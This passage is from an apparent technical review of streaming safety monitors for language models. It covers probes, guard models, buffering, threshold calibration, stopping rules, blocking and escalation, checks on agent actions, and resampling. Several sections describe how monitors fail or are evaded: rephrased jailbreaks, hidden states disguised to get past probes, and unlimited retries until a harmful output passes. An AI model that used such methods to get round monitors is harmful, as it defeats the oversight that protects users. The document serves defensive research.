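Qwen3Guard-Stream's within-prompt score of 0.798 is the best evidence of foresight in this comparison. It could rank outputs of the same prompt fairly well from the reasoning text, which many services hide from users but could show to a monitor. Its lower score over all outputs suggests that the scores it assigns are not comparable across prompts, which makes it hard to choose a single threshold. The probe did worse within prompts, so this experiment gives no evidence that hidden states predict the coming reply better than the text does. Guan and colleagues call the test exploratory, and it used only 82 prompts.

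### Unfamiliar text and deliberate attacks

A threshold that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Guan and colleagues aimed to flag 5% of safe replies, but on replies from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 17.6% of the safe ones and the rolling probe flagged 8.3%. The probe also caught only 77% of the harmful replies, and its median alarm came 31% of the way through the reply, compared with 14% before.

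Kelp has a similar weakness. Li, Wu and colleagues found that it monitored Qwen3-8B almost as well when trained on replies from the closely related Qwen3-14B as when trained on Qwen3-8B's own replies. It did much worse when trained on replies from a Llama model. Performance dropped most when one flagged token was enough to stop a reply. Training on replies from several other models at once recovered part of the loss. A company that updates its chat model would need to retest the monitor, and probably retrain it.

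Attackers make this worse because they look for text on which the monitor fails. They can rephrase a request until a text monitor no longer recognises it, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation of their monitor. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers also got past probes, by disguising the model's hidden states, and other work in which probes did worse on production traffic. Guan and colleagues fixed their own jailbreaks in advance, without taking the monitors into account, so the detection rates in their comparison are probably higher than they would be against a determined attacker.

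## When to interrupt a response and what to do next

A monitor supplies only a score, so the service has to choose the threshold at which it interrupts an output and what to do next. Both choices depend on how much harm the service can still prevent at that point, and therefore on the order of four moments. The token positions in this table are invented.

| Moment | Token | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
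| Outcome determined | 60 | Continuation sampling |
| Harmful text generated | 120 | Annotation of the finished text |
| First alarm | 135 | The monitor's scores |
| Harm exposed | 120, or 150 with a 30-token buffer | The moment the service shows the text |

Lead time is the number of tokens generated between the alarm and the moment the reader sees the harmful passage. Suppose the passage begins at token 120 and the alarm comes at token 135. If the service shows each token as soon as it is generated, the reader sees the harm before the alarm, and the lead time is −15 tokens. If the service holds back the latest 30 tokens, the passage would not appear until the model reaches token 150, so the lead time is +15 tokens, minus the time the monitor needs to compute its score. At 50 tokens per second, this buffer delays the reply by 0.6 seconds.

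The best time for an alarm in this example is between tokens 60 and 120, when the model has not yet written any harmful text and almost none of the interrupted outputs would have ended safely. An alarm before token 60 will also stop some outputs that would have been safe, because the outcome is not yet determined.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a buffer of one sentence. A guard model checks each sentence while the chat model writes the next one, and the service shows only sentences that have passed. Across five benchmarks, the guard flagged 90.5% of unsafe outputs within the first two sentences. It also flagged 7.4% of safe outputs at some point.

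A buffer also changes which alarms come in time. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor called StreamGuard to predict the average harmfulness of 16 sampled continuations. They tested it on the 813 unsafe replies that Zhao and colleagues had used for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Each reply has a marked sentence, and an alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version was on time for 92.6% of the replies, was late for 2.5%, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%.

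If the service shows each token immediately, some of those on-time alarms come after the reader has seen most of the harmful sentence. A one-sentence buffer prevents this. The test provides little evidence about harm that emerges late, though, because the marked sentence comes first in 91% of the replies.

### A stopping rule for a perfect score

Suppose the score is pₜ, the true probability that an output will end in harm, and the service stops the output the first time pₜ reaches c. At least a fraction c of the stopped outputs would then have ended in harm, because each had at least that probability of harm when it was stopped.

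The rule also limits how many outputs the service stops. Since pₜ is a martingale, its average over all runs remains p₀ even if we freeze each run's value when it first reaches c. The frozen runs contribute at least c × P(reach c) to that average, so

P(pₜ ever reaches c) ≤ p₀/c

With p₀ = 0.02 and c = 0.8, the service stops at most 2.5% of outputs. At most a fifth of those, or 0.5% of all outputs, would have ended safely.

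Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, derive the corresponding limit for safe outputs alone. For a single prompt, it is

P(stopped | safe) ≤ (1 − c)/c × p₀/(1 − p₀)

which gives 0.51% here. Their proof uses Ville's inequality, the general rule behind the first bound, which *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also uses to limit false alarms.

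Neither bound depends on the length of the output, but if a detector's errors at each token are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with length. With a 0.01% chance of a false alarm per token, a detector would flag 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5% of safe replies of 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual rates would be lower.

False alarm rates can be very high when a classifier checks a response repeatedly during generation. Yu and colleagues ran a Qwen3Guard model designed for complete replies on their own test set, which includes chains of thought. Its F1 was 95.3% on complete outputs, but when they ran it after every sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe outputs at least once. The repeated checks may not explain all of these false alarms, because unfinished text is also harder to judge.

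### Thresholds for imperfect scores

A score can be well calibrated at every position and still overstate the risk when it first crosses the threshold. Suppose half of all outputs are harmful, and a monitor looks only at the newest sentence. It gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of the sentences in harmful outputs and 20% of those in safe ones, and 0.2 to the rest. The score is calibrated, because at any given sentence 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are harmful. But if the monitor stops each output at its first 0.8, then after ten independent sentences it has stopped 89% of the safe outputs, and only 53% of the outputs it has stopped are harmful.

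The true outcome probability doesn't have this problem because it depends on the whole prefix. Therefore, a service may not be able to apply ProbGuard at every token with the same threshold, even though ProbGuard is well calibrated after ten tokens.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, instead set the threshold using complete outputs. For each safe output in a calibration set, the service records the most alarming score the monitor gave at any point. If k of the n outputs cross a threshold, that threshold is acceptable when

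(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false-alarm rate the service will accept for whole outputs. With 99 safe outputs and ε = 5%, at most four may cross. A target of 0.05% needs at least 1,999 safe outputs, none of which may cross. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated video, explains why one threshold is enough. The highest score so far can only rise, so a limit on its final value also covers every earlier moment.

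The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that holds for all but a chosen fraction of those sets, which requires a more cautious threshold. As with conformal prediction, both versions require new outputs to come from the same source as the calibration outputs. Length matters because a longer output has more chances to produce one high score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report a related problem with probes that screen prompts for cyberattacks. Attention probes trained on short prompts raised too many false alarms on long ones.

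Calibration limits how often a monitor raises false alarms, but it doesn't limit how much harm the monitor misses. Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful replies in FineHarm using a monitor trained for the task. When they used Llama Guard on conversations from an Anthropic red-teaming exercise, they caught fewer than 80% of harmful replies at every false-alarm rate they allowed.

### The cost of waiting

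Suppose that letting a harmful output through costs H, that stopping a safe one costs F, and that the service must decide now. It should stop if pₜH exceeds (1 − pₜ)F, which gives the threshold

c = F/(F + H)

A threshold of 0.8 is right only if a false stop is four times as bad as a harmful output. Few people would accept that ratio for instructions on building a weapon. If a harmful output is ten times as bad as a false stop, the threshold should be 0.09.

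Often, however, the service can wait for more information before deciding whether to stop. In the earlier invented example, p₀ is 0.30, and the first sentence moves it to 0.90 in a third of runs and to 0 in the rest. With H = 10 and F = 1, stopping at the prompt gives an average loss of 0.70, because 70% of the outputs would have been safe. Waiting for one sentence and stopping only the runs at 0.90 reduces the average loss to ⅓ × 0.10 ≈ 0.03. This advantage disappears if the first sentence is harmful and the reader has already seen it. A service that buffers its output can therefore wait for stronger evidence than one that shows every token immediately.

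*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies the similar decision of when to abandon reasoning that will probably end in a wrong answer. It proves that, under certain conditions, the best rule is to stop when the probability of success falls below a threshold. A Qwen model that solved 43% of a set of olympiad problems was right on 91% of those it answered when it could abandon nine in ten, compared with 75% under the best alternative rule. Waiting only uses more computation in that setting, so the thresholds wouldn't apply to harmful text.

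### Blocking, rewriting and escalating

The simplest response to an alarm is to replace the output with a refusal. Guan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They first made the model safer with either DPO or a form of steering called Flow, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions, which undid much of the protection. The table gives the average success rate of their two jailbreaks.

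| Version of the model | No monitor | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| DPO, then harmless fine-tuning | 50.0% | 4.2% |
| Flow | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Flow, then harmless fine-tuning | 63.9% | 5.6% |

For the fine-tuned DPO model, blocking raised refusals of harmless requests only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Corrective regeneration, which instructs the model to rewrite the flagged draft safely, also brought attack success down to 4.2%, and the model refused 12.0% of harmless requests. Its results depended more on the model than those of blocking did.

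These figures come from finished replies, which the researchers passed through a separate 32-billion-parameter model so the rolling probe could score them. The figures show that the probe's alarms are useful, but not that a service could have interrupted the replies early enough.

Steering harder after an alarm was unreliable, and at some thresholds it made the attacks more successful. Merrill and Srivastava reduced deception only modestly by steering at commitment junctures, which also suggests that steering works better alongside blocking than in place of it. Another option is to insert a second assistant header, which gives the model another chance to refuse.

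A service can also pass a flagged output to a stronger classifier. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on a probe's score. They classify a prompt as safe below the lower threshold and harmful above the upper one, and use a language model to classify those in between. Calling Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

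In an earlier version of Anthropic's two-stage system, which did not yet use probes, Cunningham and colleagues sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Such a high rate is tolerable because a first-stage alarm doesn't interrupt anyone. But if the second stage can only cancel alarms, it will also cancel some correct ones.

### Checks before an agent acts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows this trade-off in a check on a coding agent's actions. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict on each risky tool call, and a slower pass with reasoning reviews whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second pass, the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The second pair of figures matters more in practice, though the dangerous set contained only 52 real actions.

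Checking tool calls before they run makes it much easier to get enough lead time. The agent may have settled on deleting a database many steps earlier, but the deletion can't happen until the check is complete, so even an alarm on the final command is early enough. Calls that skip the check aren't protected this way. Claude Code, for example, lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without a check.

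Long sessions still accumulate false alarms. At a rate of 0.4% per checked action, 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions would have at least one if errors were independent. The system would be barely usable if each alarm ended the session. Instead, the agent is told of the denial and tries a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three denials in a row or twenty in total, the system asks the user.

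A human reviewer can be a weaker check than an automatic one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their routine permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check stopped 89%. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, which is a good reason to ask people rarely.

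### Choosing a different continuation

A service can go back to an earlier prefix and sample again instead of ending the output. It should return to a point before the harmful outcome became likely, which may be well before the alarm. In the example with the 0.90 prefix, 90% of new continuations from that prefix would end in harm, compared with 30% of new attempts from the prompt.

Einbinder and colleagues avoid going back by checking each token before they accept it. A small network estimates the probability that the reply will end safely if the model continues with that token. If the estimate is below a threshold, the software draws another candidate, and if every candidate fails, it takes the one with the highest estimate. The share of harmless replies rose from 84% to 93.5% on one dataset and from 76% to 93.5% on another. The settings that produced those gains allowed the filter to alter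 up to 45% of the replies that would have been safe anyway on the first dataset, and up to 85% on the second. Replacing a token is much less disruptive to the user than a refusal, but altering that many safe replies would still be a lot of interference.

Future Probe Controlled Generation, the method by Kortukov and colleagues described earlier, compares whole candidate sentences and keeps the one with the best forecast from a probe. It reduced R1-Distill-Llama-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 70.2% to 29.0%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 15.7% to 3.3%. Using more candidates strengthens the control but takes more computation.

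Probes trained only on final answers (detection probes) forecast worse than probes trained on the whole output (prediction probes) for every behaviour tested. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and closed in the final answer.

Kortukov and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in how models represent present and future behaviour, but part of it may arise because the detection probes were not trained on reasoning text. Either way, a probe that works well for blocking harmful passages may not reliably predict which sentence will lead to one.

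They also compared sentence selection with ordinary steering of the hidden states. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering made the text less natural, as measured by perplexity, in 9 of 12 tests, while sentence selection did so in only 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, steering had a stronger effect in 3 of the 6 tests but ruined almost every output in the other 3, including the refusal test.

### Outputs that would have been safe

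One objection to acting on forecasts is that it penalises outputs for harm that would never have occurred. This is true at any threshold below 1. Two runs with the same prefix are identical when the alarm comes, so a rule based on the prefix can't stop only the one that would become harmful. Telling them apart requires letting both continue until they differ.

False stops also mostly affect people with borderline requests. At c = 0.8, at most 0.025% of safe replies are stopped for a prompt with p₀ = 0.001, but up to 10.7% for one with p₀ = 0.30. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble ordinary defensive security work. For these users, a check by a stronger classifier or a short delay is much easier to justify than a refusal.

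Once a service stops an output, it can't observe how that output would have ended. But it can estimate its false-stop rate by letting a random sample of flagged outputs finish without showing them to users, and having a judge label them.

### Retrying until an output passes

Resampling creates a different problem. If a service keeps drawing new outputs until one passes the monitor, any harmful output that gets through is one the monitor missed. The table shows how often the user receives a harmful output if the monitor catches 90% of harmful outputs, flags 5% of safe ones, and makes independent errors on each attempt.

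| Harmful share of attempts | Block after one alarm | Up to three attempts, then block | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 98% | 9.8% | 26.1% | 83.8% |

Retrying an ordinary borderline request does little damage and usually gives the user a safe answer. But when a jailbreak nearly always works, unlimited retries remove almost all of the monitor's protection, because the model produces very few safe outputs and the monitor eventually misses a harmful one. Several alarms in a row suggest that the request is a jailbreak, so the service should stop retrying. Claude Code's limit on repeated denials has this effect.

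Selection can also make a method look better than it is. Einbinder and colleagues used the same Llama model to label the training data for their safety estimator and to judge the final replies. If that model fails to detect some kind of harm, the estimator may learn to favour replies that contain it, and the evaluation will count those replies as an improvement. A second judge not used in training would help reveal this.
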